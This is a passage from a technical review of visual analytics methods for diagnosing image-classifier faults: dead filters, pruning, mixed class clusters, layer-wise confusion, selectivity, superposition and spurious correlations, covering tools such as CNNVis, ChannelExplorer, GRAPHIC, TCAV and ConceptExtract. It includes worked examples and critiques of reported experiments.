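A feature can be useful in one part of an image and meaningless in another, but DeepEyes has no view that shows this. Garcia, Falcão and colleagues raised this objection in 2019 in *A Methodology for Neural Network Architectural Tuning Using Activation Occurrence Maps*, and built their method around position. For each filter and class, an Activation Occurrence Map records the share of the class's training images that give a positive activation at each position of the feature map. The method counts positive activations instead of averaging their strength because two filters can detect the same feature at different strengths, and the next layer's weights determine how much the strength matters.

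A second map compares the classes. The selectivity of a position for a class is the average difference between the share of that class's images for which the position is positive and the same share for each other class. If a position is positive for 90 percent of koalas, 20 percent of red pandas and 10 percent of ladybugs, its selectivity for koalas is (0.7 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.75. A position with a selectivity near zero for every class helps little in telling the classes apart. For layers too large to inspect map by map, a matrix gives the average difference between every pair of filters.

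The analyst starts at the first layer, removes filters that aren't selective for anything, and keeps only the most selective filter from each group of near-duplicates. The analyst then freezes the weights of the edited layer, retrains the layers after it, and undoes the edit if performance has dropped too far. If two classes activate the same filters throughout a layer, that layer needs more filters, and if the last hidden layer still confuses classes, the network needs more layers.

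The researchers tried the removals on a digit network and on a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The accuracies are percentages on the test set.

| Network | Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | First layer cut from 16 filters to 5 | 96.96 | 96.93 |
| Digits | Second layer cut as well | 96.93 | 97.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | First layer cut from 64 filters to 20 | 80.54 | 81.20 |
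| CIFAR-10 | Sixth layer cut from 64 filters to 35 | 80.54 | 80.43 |

Two of the scores went up, but each edited network also received another round of training. The researchers don't report how the unedited network would have scored after the same training, so it is unclear whether the extra filters had been causing errors through overfitting.

They never tested adding filters. In the sixth layer of the CIFAR-10 network, no filter responded to nearly all cats or nearly all deer. They interpreted this as a sign that the sixth layer or an earlier one needed more filters, but their experiment then removed 29 filters from the sixth layer.

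*CNNPruner*, a later visual analytics system by Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), focuses on removing filters. The user sets a target for the network's size or accuracy, tries different pruning plans, and retrains the smaller network to recover lost accuracy.

### Which of these faults cause errors?

An unused filter is usually not a root cause of errors. If its output is zero on every image, removing it leaves every prediction unchanged, including the wrong ones. The digit network that Pezzotti and colleagues trimmed got about 180 of 10,000 images wrong both before and after trimming. The reason to remove unused filters is that they waste memory and computing time. They may still be a warning, since a layer with ten dead filters has ten fewer working filters than its designer intended. If too few remain for the task, deleting the dead ones won't help.

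An undetected pattern is a better candidate for the root cause of an error. If no filter in a layer responds to a patch, later layers that depend on that layer receive almost no information about the patch. This is harmless when the patch is blank background around a digit, but it may matter in a geometric composition, where plain surfaces can define the style.

Garcia and colleagues come closest to testing this link. In the sixth layer of their CIFAR-10 network, they removed all the filters selective for one class and measured accuracy on images of that class. Accuracy fell sharply whichever class they chose, so a shortage of suitable filters can produce errors. When they instead kept only the selective filters, accuracy on the class rose. This rise is less impressive than it sounds, because a network with only cat filters may classify almost everything as a cat, which would raise its accuracy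 on cats but make it much worse on dogs.

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports a similar effect within classes. Changing a few critical neurons strongly affected accuracy on minority groups, such as images of a class on an unusual background, but hardly affected accuracy on the majority. A filter can therefore look unimportant on average over all images and still be essential for a few of them.

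### A filter may be silent for a reason

For the same reason, "dead" always means dead on a particular sample. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, trained fully connected networks with six hidden layers of 4,096 units until they fitted their training images very closely. In the last hidden layer, the share of units that were silent for an average class ranged from 24 percent on CIFAR-10 to 56 percent on CIFAR-100. Most of these units were active for other classes: 2,082 units on CIFAR-10, and 4,095 of the 4,096 on CIFAR-100, were silent for some classes and active for others. An analyst who looked at only one class would have dismissed as useless some units that the network needed for another. According to *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, a high proportion of dead neurons may indicate either trouble in training or an unrepresentative sample.

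The cause of a filter that really is dead may also lie outside its layer. In *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, Norton (2026) studied small Atari-playing networks whose early layers keep their random starting weights while the later layers learn. The number of units that survived in the first trained layer depended on the offset, his term for the distance of the average input from zero divided by the spread of the inputs. If the inputs form a tight group far from zero, a unit with random weights tends to be either on or off for all of them. A ReLU unit that is always off receives no training signal, so it stays off.

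Most of the screen in the game Pong is a bright, unchanging background, which makes the offset large. Only 3 to 6 of the layer's 64 units survived. When Norton subtracted the average screen from every screen, 59 to 63 survived, and the networks reached a score within 5 million steps that they had previously failed to reach in 50 million. An analyst with a heatmap might have called the layer oversized and deleted about 60 units without fixing the real problem, the uncentred input.

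More live units didn't always help. In Breakout, a lower learning rate kept more units alive but scores were worse, possibly because the lower rate itself slowed learning. In earlier, much longer runs, networks with 3 to 8 live units had reached expert play in Pong. These are small networks in an unusual arrangement, but Norton also found that subtracting the mean input kept far more units alive in image classifiers. The training algorithm can also matter. In *The Growth Path Is the Missing Half of Neural Networks* (2026), networks trained on a stream of changing tasks accumulated about twice as many inactive units with the common optimiser Adam as with plain gradient descent.

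In the digit network, ten filters barely activate, either because the task needs only the other ten or because something about the inputs or the training kept these ten from learning. Removing them did not reduce accuracy, but nobody tried to revive them, which might have improved it.

### Activation alone is a poor measure of use

Activation is most reliable for detecting dead neurons in plain ReLU networks. In *Measure gradients, not activations!*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) show that it becomes unreliable in networks that merge several branches, rescale activations within a layer, or use an alternative to ReLU that lets negative values through. They study networks that learn control tasks by trial and error, and look for neurons that have stopped learning so they can reset them. They score each neuron by dividing the size of the training signal that reaches it by the average for its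 layer. On one task, the older activation-based method missed neurons that could no longer learn and reset others that still could.

Another option is to trace a unit's influence forward to the output. *The Growth Path Is the Missing Half of Neural Networks* scores units by a quantity that flows back from the outputs through activations and the absolute values of weights. The researchers silenced a quarter of the units in each of three layers. Silencing the highest-scoring quarter lowered accuracy by 21.5, 7.9 and 2.7 percentage points, while silencing a random quarter lowered it by 5.3, 2.8 and 1.1. Silencing the lowest-scoring quarter never lowered it by more than 0.65. Neither DeepEyes nor Garcia and colleagues include a comparison with randomly chosen units.

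Silencing units without retraining is also a stricter test than removing them and retraining, because a network can learn to replace what it has lost. In *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026), removing the 10% of neurons with the largest weights reduced two image classifiers to chance accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 20 epochs of retraining (passes through the training data) didn't repair them. When any other group was removed, retraining restored the accuracy. Those neurons may still have been useful before the rest learned to replace them. An unchanged score after retraining therefore shows that the network can do without a filter, which is enough for a designer who wants a smaller network, but it doesn't prove that the filter was idle.

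A network without dead units can still be too large. *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (2025) describes tiny digit classifiers with 12 to 24 hidden neurons, none of which were dead, even after 95 percent of the weights were removed. The surplus was in the connections, so a heatmap of filters would not reveal it.

### What a smaller network can lose

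Pruning can create errors that go unnoticed if overall accuracy is the only check. In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) tested four pruning methods on two convolutional networks, using chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. The most common X-ray label had 44,625 training images and the rarest had 88. With all four methods, performance generally fell earlier and further on rare conditions than on common ones, and much of this decline was hidden in the average. The researchers suspect that the networks have many redundant features for common conditions and few for rare ones.

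They removed individual weights, so the result doesn't carry over directly to whole filters. But the risk is easy to see in the Activation Heatmap. A filter that responds only to a condition found in one image out of 500 will rarely activate, so an analyst who sorts by activation frequency will find it next to the dead filters.

Some of the harm may come from how people prune. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) notes that earlier studies of image classifiers found the same concentration of losses in rare and atypical cases, and that researchers have treated it as an unavoidable result of lower capacity. In small networks that detect intrusions into connected devices, most of the damage came instead from pruning every layer separately, which can be avoided.

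Whole layers raise the same difficulty. Researchers now look for unnecessary layers in transformers, and *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers* (2026) examines what happens when parts of layers are removed from a trained image model without retraining it. A common shortcut is to look for layers whose output closely resembles their input. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) cautions that this similarity doesn't establish that a layer is redundant, since later layers may need the small change it makes. It also cites work on language models in which the layers that seemed redundant depended on the objective used to identify them. A layer that is unnecessary for one purpose may be needed for another, much as AlexNet's face filter was useful for recognising objects but nearly useless for recognising styles.

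## Why do some groups of neurons respond to several classes at once?

A filter can be active, distinct from its neighbours and important to the output, and still respond to both trucks and automobiles. If many filters in a layer do this, the network may be losing the distinction between the two classes there. But this is harder to diagnose than a dead filter, because almost every neuron responds to several classes to some degree, and the layer may be working normally.

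*Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2016) describes CNNVis, a system that groups neurons to show analysts which classes they respond to. The team designed it over twelve months with six deep-learning researchers, three of whom are co-authors of the paper.

### How CNNVis groups neurons

CNNVis treats a network as a directed acyclic graph, which is a set of points joined by arrows that never lead back to their starting point. The points are neurons and the arrows are connections. Since a drawing of millions of arrows would be unreadable, CNNVis condenses the graph. It divides the layers into groups at each pooling layer and shows one representative layer from each group. Within a layer, it describes every neuron by its average activation on each class:

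a_n(c) = (1/N_c) × Σ a_n(s), summed over the N_c training images s of class c

With ten classes, a list of ten numbers represents each neuron, however many training images there are. A clustering algorithm then groups neurons with similar lists. CNNVis offers K-means, which requires the number of clusters in advance, and MeanShift, which doesn't.

Suppose a layer has three neurons with these average activations:

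| Neuron | Koala | Red panda | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 9 |

The distance between the lists for A and B is √(1² + 1² + 1²), or about 1.7, while C is more than 12 away from both. With two clusters, A and B share one and C is alone in the other. Liu and colleagues call a cluster "impure" if the image patches that activate its neurons most strongly come from different classes. A's strongest patches probably show koalas and B's probably show red pandas, so their cluster is impure. C's strongest patches show pizza, so its cluster is pure.

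The mixed cluster may still distinguish the two animals. If the next layer subtracts B's activation from A's, the result is 1 for the average koala and −1 for the average red panda. Whether this works on individual photographs depends on how much the activations vary around their averages, which the lists don't show.

CNNVis displays each cluster as a rectangle filled with image patches. It shows each neuron as the patch that activates it most, and the analyst can switch to any of the neuron's top five. More important neurons get larger patches, with importance measured by activation or by contribution to the final result. Packing patches of different sizes into a small rectangle is computationally hard, and an existing algorithm took over an hour to pack 25, so CNNVis splits each cluster into small subgroups and packs those separately.

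The analyst can also switch from patches to a matrix where each row is a neuron, each column is a class, and the colour of each cell shows the neuron's average activation for that class. CNNVis puts similar rows next to each other, so neurons with the same pattern form visible blocks. If a neuron seems to be in the wrong cluster, the analyst can drag it to another one.

CNNVis then simplifies the connections between clusters. For each connected pair, it averages the positive and negative weights separately, because weights of 0.8 and −0.8 would otherwise cancel out and make a strong connection look absent. It also looks for biclusters, which are sets of input and output clusters that are all joined by strong connections of similar size. It draws the connections in each bicluster as a bundle, with green for positive weights and red for negative ones. It hides weak connections unless the analyst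 asks for them.

### Network depth and width

One of the six researchers tried CNNVis on a base network and several variants. The base network had ten convolutional layers and was trained on CIFAR-10. Some neurons in its lower layers responded to wheels, which trucks and automobiles share. Mixed clusters became rarer in higher layers, and every cluster in the top convolutional layer looked pure. The network still misclassified 11.33 percent of the test images. Purity is judged from the patches that activate a neuron most, so it is weak evidence about images that activate the neuron only moderately, and many of the errors may be among those.

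| Network | Test error (%) | What the researcher saw |
|---|---|---|
| Base, 10 convolutional layers | 11.33 | Pure clusters in the top convolutional layer |
| 7 convolutional layers | 11.94 | Many more mixed clusters near the top |
| 20 convolutional layers | 14.77 | Consecutive layers with almost only positive weights |
| Base, four times as wide | 12.33 | Near-duplicate neurons in the lower layers |
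| Base, a quarter as wide | 17.39 | Several mixed clusters in the last convolutional layer |

The number of mixed clusters was a poor guide to the number of errors. The seven-layer network had many more mixed clusters than the base network but made only 61 more errors on 10,000 images. The 20-layer network made 344 more, and the researcher traced its problems to a different pattern. Layers that take their inputs from ReLU never receive negative values. If their weights are positive too, the sums are mostly positive and ReLU passes them on unchanged. Several such layers in a row do little more than one linear step could, so he concluded that some were redundant and might be hurting performance.

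In the widest network, the loss was 0.04 on the training images and 0.51 on the test images, a clear sign of overfitting. The high-level features looked normal, but several neurons in the lower layers had learned almost the same feature, as their activations confirmed. The researcher said he could already tell from the numbers that a network was overfitting, but that CNNVis helped him find the layers to make narrower.

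In the narrowest network, one cluster in the last convolutional layer was represented by image patches of three trucks and an automobile, and the neuron with the automobile patch had similar average activations on both classes. The researcher took this as a reason for the network's lower accuracy. However, he had chosen the two classes in advance because they are similar, and Liu and colleagues give only the overall error, not the number of trucks mistaken for automobiles. The comparison supports the idea that too few filters led to both the mixed responses and the errors, but it doesn't establish that the mixed responses caused the errors.

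### A training run that got stuck

Another researcher on the team had replaced the base network's softmax output with the raw scores and its loss with the hinge loss, which penalises a network unless the correct class scores higher than the others by a margin. The loss stopped falling at about 2.0. He spent a long time printing debugging information, then gave up.

An analyst using CNNVis first coloured the connections by how much their weights were changing. The connections below the top two layers were barely visible, so their weights had almost stopped changing. He then coloured the connections by weight and found that nearly all the weights were negative. In the matrices, whole clusters of neurons had zero activation on every class, and the share of such neurons grew from the lower layers to the higher ones.

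When non-negative inputs are multiplied by mostly negative weights, the resulting sums are mostly negative. ReLU turns negative sums into zeros, and neurons that output zero receive no updates. The researcher added batch normalization before every ReLU, which recentres and rescales the sums so that they are no longer mostly negative. The network then trained successfully and reached an error of 9.43 percent.

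This is the strongest of the CNNVis cases because the repair followed from the diagnosis and the network started to learn. But batch normalization often helps training for other reasons, so the final error can't be attributed entirely to removing this fault. The clusters that revealed the fault were also inactive rather than responsive to several classes, so the case supports the use of the activation matrix more than the use of purity as a measure of network health.

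### When mixing is normal

Pezzotti and colleagues object to the way CNNVis clusters early neurons by label, because neurons learn to separate labels only in the last layers. They give the example of an early filter that detects a round shape found in both eyes and portholes. Its class averages would show that it responds to cats and rockets, but not what it detects. They also point out that CNNVis needs hours of preprocessing, so it can't follow a network during training.

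Liu and colleagues partly agree. They prefer mixed clusters in the lower layers, where neurons should detect many kinds of features, and pure ones in the higher layers. But this doesn't answer the whole objection, because a stripe detector and a colour-patch detector can have similar class averages and end up in the same cluster. This seems to have happened in the base network, where the researcher found a colour-patch neuron among stripe neurons and moved it by hand.

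Whether mixing at a given layer is a fault therefore depends on whether the remaining layers can still separate the classes. The output layer can only take weighted sums of the last hidden layer's activations. If no weighted sum separates trucks from automobiles, some errors between them are unavoidable. At earlier layers, mixing is harder to judge because a later layer may still separate the classes, so an analyst needs a comparison. The analyst can compare the network with a more accurate one for the same task. If trucks and automobiles separate at the eighth layer of the more accurate network but remain mixed at the same relative depth in the faulty one, the layers up to that depth are worth examining. The analyst can also compare pairs of classes within one network. Similar classes usually separate later than dissimilar ones, so trucks still mixed with frogs halfway through the network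 are more worrying than trucks still mixed with automobiles.

All these comparisons require a measure of separation at each layer, and class averages for single neurons are a crude one.

### ChannelExplorer: following individual images through the layers

*ChannelExplorer* (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, 2025) is a tool that compares images instead of class averages. It reduces each feature map to one number that measures how strongly the map responds to an image. By default, this is the sum of the absolute activations above an automatically chosen threshold. A layer with 2,000 feature maps therefore produces 2,000 numbers per image. To keep the display readable, the tool clusters the images of each class by these numbers and shows an example from each cluster.

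The analyst can open three views for any layer:

- A scatterplot places images with similar responses close together. Outlines mark clusters that the tool computed before projecting the points onto the plane, which helps the analyst spot distortions.
- A similarity matrix compares the strongest feature maps for each pair of images. It uses the unweighted form of the Jaccard index from DeepEyes, which is the number of maps on both lists divided by the number on either.
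- A heatmap has a row for each feature map and a column for each image, grouped by class. A map that responds to every image of one class makes an unbroken stripe.

ChannelExplorer also uses the similarities to build a hierarchy of classes for each layer. The network may respond similarly to images of different classes, and images of one class may fall into separate groups, which a class average would hide.

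The 2026 journal version of *ChannelExplorer* examines InceptionV3, an ImageNet classifier. In its last convolutional block, images of oxen formed two groups, one mostly of musk oxen and the other of bulls. Images of bison also formed two groups, one with cold surroundings and one with hot surroundings. When the researchers gave each group its own class and retrained the final layer with 1,002 classes instead of 1,000, accuracy stayed the same. The network could therefore tell the groups apart, but there is no sign that combining each pair in one class had been causing errors.

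A more useful split appeared among 50 images labelled "tiger cat", a kind of domestic cat. In the last three of the network's eleven main blocks, a small group of images was consistently separate from the rest. These were photographs of tigers. Some feature maps in these blocks responded to the cats but not to the tigers. Here the fault was in the labels, which put both animals in one class even though the network had separated them.

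Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues also looked at feature maps that respond to every class without forming stripes. Many of these maps in InceptionV3's last block responded to the borders or corners of images. The researchers ranked the maps by how much their responses differed between classes and removed them, starting with those that differed least. Removing 74 percent of the maps lowered the network's mean average precision on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images from 0.500 to 0.498, where 1 is perfect. The layer might also tolerate losing that many maps at random, so the result is weak support for the ranking. But it suggests these unselective maps weren't causing many errors, since removing them didn't raise the score.

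Whether mixing matters also depends on the network's task. In a network trained to distinguish real high-resolution photographs from artificially sharpened ones, coral reefs and cliffs produced similar responses, as did orangutans and Persian cats. The researchers suggest that the network relies on stony and furry textures. Its task doesn't require telling an orangutan from a cat, so this mixing isn't a fault.

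They conclude that early layers in modern networks extract simple features and don't classify, and that tools such as Blocks, which use the class hierarchy to adjust early layers, therefore don't apply to them. That may be too strong, because simple features such as colour can separate broad groups of classes even if no layer is devoted to classification.

### GRAPHIC: a confusion matrix for every layer

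A more direct way to test how well a layer separates classes is to train a small classifier on its activations. Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026) do this in *The Confusion is Real* with a method called GRAPHIC. They leave the network unchanged and feed one layer's activations *h* into a linear classifier, which computes softmax(W*h* + b), as an output layer would. They train its weights W and biases b on 80 percent of the training images and test it on images it wasn't trained on.

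When the classifier is trained on the true labels, its accuracy measures how well weighted sums of that layer's activations can separate the classes. Training it on the network's own predictions instead shows how far the layer already supports the network's final answers, including the wrong ones.

A linear classifier combines neurons, so it can find distinctions that cluster purity misses. In the example with three neurons, it could separate koalas from red pandas by subtracting B's activation from A's, if the activations don't vary too much.

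GRAPHIC turns each classifier's confusion matrix into a graph. Every class is a point, and an arrow from class *i* to class *j* has a weight A_ij, the share of images of class *i* that the classifier assigns to class *j*. An algorithm then looks for communities, which are groups of classes confused with one another more often than chance would predict. It chooses the grouping with the highest modularity:

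Q = (1/t) × Σ (A_ij − out_i × in_j / t), summed over pairs of classes in the same group

Here *t* is the total weight of all arrows, out_i is the weight leaving class *i*, and in_j is the weight arriving at class *j*. The term out_i × in_j / t is the weight expected if confusions were spread at random.

Fröhlich and colleagues applied this to ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. After one pass through the data, accuracy was 3.14 percent and the network assigned many images to a few classes, such as "computer keyboard", "sea" and "possum". Changing the order of the training images changed which classes these were. By the end of training, accuracy was 70.26 percent and the confusions fell into recognisable groups such as trees and people. The early layers still had more confusions and less distinct groups than the last layer, which supports the view that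 mixing classes in early layers is normal.

Some early confusions were still informative. In the second of the four blocks examined, the classifiers often mistook flatfish for men but not men for flatfish. Many of the flatfish photographs show anglers holding up their catch. A symmetric measure such as ChannelExplorer's similarity matrix can't show that a confusion runs in only one direction.

The network still confused maples and oaks in its last layer. Most maples in the dataset have red or yellow autumn leaves, while most oaks are green, so the researchers recoloured the leaves in five photographs of each. The network then correctly classified one maple it had previously classified as an oak, and the probability of "oak" fell for all the recoloured oaks. This shows that colour affects the prediction, though the test used only ten images. The researchers recommend using photographs from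 all seasons but don't report retraining the network with them.

The network also confused men, women, boys, girls and babies. When 31 people labelled the same validation images, they made fewer errors than the network but in similar patterns, especially among boys, girls and babies. Some images were too poor to judge and others showed an adult holding a baby, so extra filters would help little with images like these.

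GRAPHIC also shows that the relationship between depth and class separation differs between architectures. In ResNet-50, separation by true label increased with depth and during training. In a vision transformer, it rose in every layer examined as training began, then fell in the early layers while continuing to rise in the later ones. The same happened in versions with 4, 8 and 12 layers. An analyst used to convolutional networks might mistake the drop for damage, although the final layers were still improving.

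A linear classifier measures what information could be read from a layer, but the rest of the network may not use that information. High accuracy at a middle layer therefore rules out the possibility that an error occurred because the network had already lost the distinction between the classes, but that distinction may still not reach the output.

### Changing selectivity during training

CNNVis treats pure clusters in the top layers as a sign of a good network. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested a closely related assumption by making neurons more or less selective and measuring what happened to accuracy. They define the class selectivity of a feature map as:

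selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the map's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over the other classes. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. A map that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. In the earlier example, neuron A scores (8 − 3.5) / (8 + 3.5), or about 0.39. B scores 0.33 and C scores 0.89.

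Earlier studies had mostly used ablation, with conflicting results. Leavitt and Morcos argue that ablation can't show whether networks need class-selective neurons, because it removes a neuron from a network that learned to work with it. In 2018, for example, Zhou and colleagues found that ablating class-selective neurons lowers accuracy on specific classes, though not always on the class a neuron is selective for. The trained network therefore relied on those neurons, but a network trained differently might never have needed them.

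They therefore added selectivity to the loss:

loss = usual classification loss − α × average selectivity

Training lowers the loss, so a negative α pushes the network towards less selective neurons and a positive α pushes it towards more selective ones. The researchers left out the output layer, which has to be selective, and trained each version 20 times from different random starts.

ResNet18, trained on the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet with the usual loss, had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.57 percent. Reducing selectivity to 0.22 raised accuracy to 53.60 percent. At 0.12, accuracy was about the same as with the usual loss, and it declined once selectivity fell below about 0.10. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting, and the strongest setting reduced accuracy to about 25 percent.

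Two other networks, both trained on CIFAR-10, didn't improve with lower selectivity but lost little accuracy. ResNet20 kept its accuracy when selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and lost about 2 percent when selectivity fell almost to zero. A network similar to VGG16 lost about 1 percent when selectivity fell to a tenth of its usual level.

A network could satisfy the new loss by moving selectivity from single neurons into combinations of them, such as A minus B. To check for this, the researchers searched for the most selective weighted combinations. In most layers, these became less selective too, so the network hadn't simply moved its selectivity into them. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum selectivity hardly changed, so selective combinations were still available there even when individual neurons responded to several classes.

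These results suggest that a mixed cluster is not a defect in itself. Networks with more mixed neurons were at least as accurate as ordinary ones, and forcing neurons to be purer lowered accuracy. The results were similar when the researchers applied the pressure only to the last three layers.

But they don't show that every mixed cluster is harmless. A network trained to have less selective neurons can learn to spread the distinction between classes across many of them, while a network with too few filters may never learn the distinction. Both networks would contain mixed clusters, and the selectivity score can't be used to distinguish them, because a neuron that carries some information about many classes gets a low score. Leavitt and Morcos limit their conclusions to convolutional image classifiers.

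Class selectivity also depends on the stage of training. According to *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), selective neurons appear in early and intermediate layers during the first few epochs, when ablating them does much more damage than it does later. Preventing them from emerging in those epochs lowered training accuracy. The paper describes the selective neurons in a finished network as a vestige of that period, so a pure neuron in an early layer may contribute less to the network's output than the mixed neurons around it.

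One neuron in the narrow CNNVis network responded equally to trucks and automobiles. A useful way to test whether this explains the errors would be to train a linear classifier on the whole last hidden layer. If the classifier separated the two classes well on new images, the mixed neuron would be a poor explanation. If it failed, but the same test succeeded on a wider network, the shortage of filters would be a much more convincing cause.

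## When does a network entangle concepts that should be separate?

A neuron that responds to both trucks and automobiles may simply detect wheels, but other neurons respond to things with nothing obvious in common, such as bridges and dogs. A network can also keep two concepts in separate neurons and still use one to identify the other, as when it recognises a fish by the hands that hold it. Both are forms of concept entanglement, but giving unrelated concepts separate neurons would not fix the second.

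### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

*NeuroInspect* (Ju, Park and Lee, 2023) describes a neuron in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-18, an ImageNet classifier, that responds to long diagonal lines (as in suspension bridges), animal faces (as in Shih-Tzus and orangutans) and groups of round holes (as in saltshakers). Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

The main proposed explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a combination of neurons instead of one of its own. Suppose that grass activates neuron 1, stripes activate neuron 2, and bicycle wheels activate both. Two neurons then represent three concepts, and each neuron responds to two unrelated things. The next layer can detect a wheel when both neurons are active, which works as long as grass and stripes rarely appear together. But a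 tiger in a meadow also activates both neurons, so the network may detect a wheel that isn't there.

If superposition works like this, it does little harm when concepts are rare, and its errors occur on unusual combinations of concepts. So an analyst who tested the network on grass alone and on stripes alone would find nothing wrong.

Some neurons may only look polysemantic, like Pezzotti and colleagues' detector of round shapes in eyes and portholes. The holes and animal faces in ResNet-18 may likewise share an unnamed pattern of dark round spots. Sparse autoencoders, which are designed to separate superposed concepts, are best known from work on language models.

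### When a class depends on what surrounds it

The tench is a freshwater fish and one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Anglers photograph their catch, so many of the training images show a person holding the fish. A network can lower its loss by treating people as evidence for "tench". This is called a spurious correlation, because the class comes to depend on a concept that appears alongside the fish but isn't part of it.

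Summit, a system that Hohman, Park and colleagues published in 2020, exposed this dependence with an attribution graph for each class. Each node is a feature map that images of the class often activate strongly, and a link joins feature maps in successive layers where one contributes strongly to the other. The graph summarises many images, so unlike a heatmap for one photograph, it can show the features they have in common. Person-related features were prominent in the graph for "tench", where an analyst would expect scales and fins.

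That network was InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. Zhao, Xu and colleagues used their own system, ConceptExtract, to find the same dependence in ResNet-101 (*Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models*). They suggest that the training data caused it, since two different architectures learned the same cue. Anglers also seem to explain why Fröhlich and colleagues' classifiers mistook flatfish for men.

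A cue like this can be hard to find by grouping errors, because relying on the people in the pictures raises the network's accuracy if the test photographs also show anglers. The network would make mistakes on photographs of a tench under water, or of a person holding some other fish.

A projection can reveal the cue even when there are no errors to examine. *Concept splatters* (Grossmann, Gröller and Waldner, 2022) draws regions around dense groups of images from the same WordNet category. Four people tried the system, three of them on ImageNet. One of them, a science communicator with basic knowledge of machine learning, noticed a small, isolated region of fish held by people. The region shows that the network represents these photographs differently from other photographs of fish, but not how much the people affect its prediction.

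### Measuring how much a class depends on a concept

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV, is a common way to measure such a dependence. Kim and colleagues introduced it in 2018, and many later systems build on it. To test whether stripes matter for "zebra", an analyst goes through these steps:

1. Collect images of stripes and a set of counterexamples without stripes.
2. Run both sets through the network and record their activations at one layer.
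3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. Its boundary is a flat surface in latent space, and the concept activation vector, *v*, is the direction at right angles to that surface, pointing towards the stripes.
4. For each zebra photograph *x*, compute how the score for "zebra" would change if the layer's activations moved a tiny step along *v*.

The last quantity is the directional derivative:

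S(x) = g(x) · v

Here g(x) is the gradient, a list of how fast the zebra score rises with each activation. If the gradient is (2, −1) and the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8), then S = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. S is positive, so a little more "stripe" would raise the zebra score for this photograph.

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S is positive. If 150 of 200 zebra photographs have a positive derivative, the score is 150/200 = 0.75. The score depends only on the sign of each derivative, so a derivative of 0.0004 counts as much as one of 4. A score of 0.75 therefore doesn't mean that stripes supply 75 percent of the evidence for "zebra".

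To interpret a score of 0.75, the analyst also needs to know how meaningless directions score. Gradients for images of the same class often point in similar directions, so a random vector can align with most of them, or with hardly any, by chance. The analyst measures this by training vectors on sets of random images that represent no concept. A score of 0.75 for stripes is unremarkable if the random vectors' scores range from 0.2 to 0.8, but if nearly all of them fall between 0.4 and 0.6, the network is probably sensitive to the stripe direction.

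The results also depend partly on which counterexamples happen to be chosen. In *ConceptExplainer*, Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) train 20 vectors for each concept, using random sets of counterexamples, and average the scores. They filter out concepts whose scores don't differ significantly from 0.5.

### A shadow over lost cargo

TCAV requires someone to supply the concept. ConceptExtract helps an analyst find one. It cuts photographs into patches and arranges them so that patches with similar activations lie close together, with colours showing where the network's predictions are wrong. The analyst marks a few patches that contain a suspected concept and a few that don't, and the system trains a small network, the concept extractor, to recognise the concept in the other patches. The analyst then corrects mistakes the extractor made with high confidence and retrains it. Each round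 took about 50 seconds in one of the examples.

Zhao and colleagues applied this to a network that detects lost cargo and other small obstacles on roads. The network labels every pixel as road, lost cargo or background. In their usage scenario, an analyst notices that it sometimes misses an object in a tree's shadow. To check whether this is a coincidence, she trains a "shadow" extractor, takes the 50 patches with the highest confidence, and examines the network's predictions on the photographs they came from. The network does worse on these than on photographs that contain other concepts. TCAV scores also indicate that shadows influence all three labels.

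To repair the network, the researchers drew artificial shadows across the cargo in the training images and continued training. They measured the result by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover. If the network marks 80 pixels as cargo, the real object covers 70, and 50 pixels are in both, the IoU is 50 / (80 + 70 − 50), or 50 percent.

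| Network | Lost cargo before | Lost cargo after | Road before | Road after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-FCN | 50.6 | 53.1 | 75.8 | 83.6 |
| DeepLabV3+ | 57.4 | 58.6 | 82.8 | 82.8 |

Detection of lost cargo improved in both networks, which supports the diagnosis. But in DenseNet-FCN, the network under investigation, the IoU for road rose three times as much as the IoU for lost cargo, even though the new shadows were added around the cargo. The further training may have helped regardless of the shadows. The researchers don't report results for a copy trained equally long without the added shadows, or separate results for photographs with real shadows.

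It is also debatable whether this was entanglement, because the network may have learned to treat dark patches as road, or a shaded object may just be hard to see. Artificial shadows would help in either case. Zhao and colleagues got outside feedback from one industry expert with more than 15 years in computer vision, who saw the system in a video call and thought it had great potential for collecting similar cases.

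### Stripes or wrong labels?

ImageNet's "tiger cat" class shows how a plausible concept can distract from the real cause of errors. With ConceptExtract, an analyst sees that patches with orange and black stripes often come from misclassified photographs. TCAV scores show that stripes matter for "tiger", "tiger cat" and "tabby", and the network often confuses the three. Zhao and colleagues conclude that stripes are the main reason for the confusion between tigers and tiger cats.

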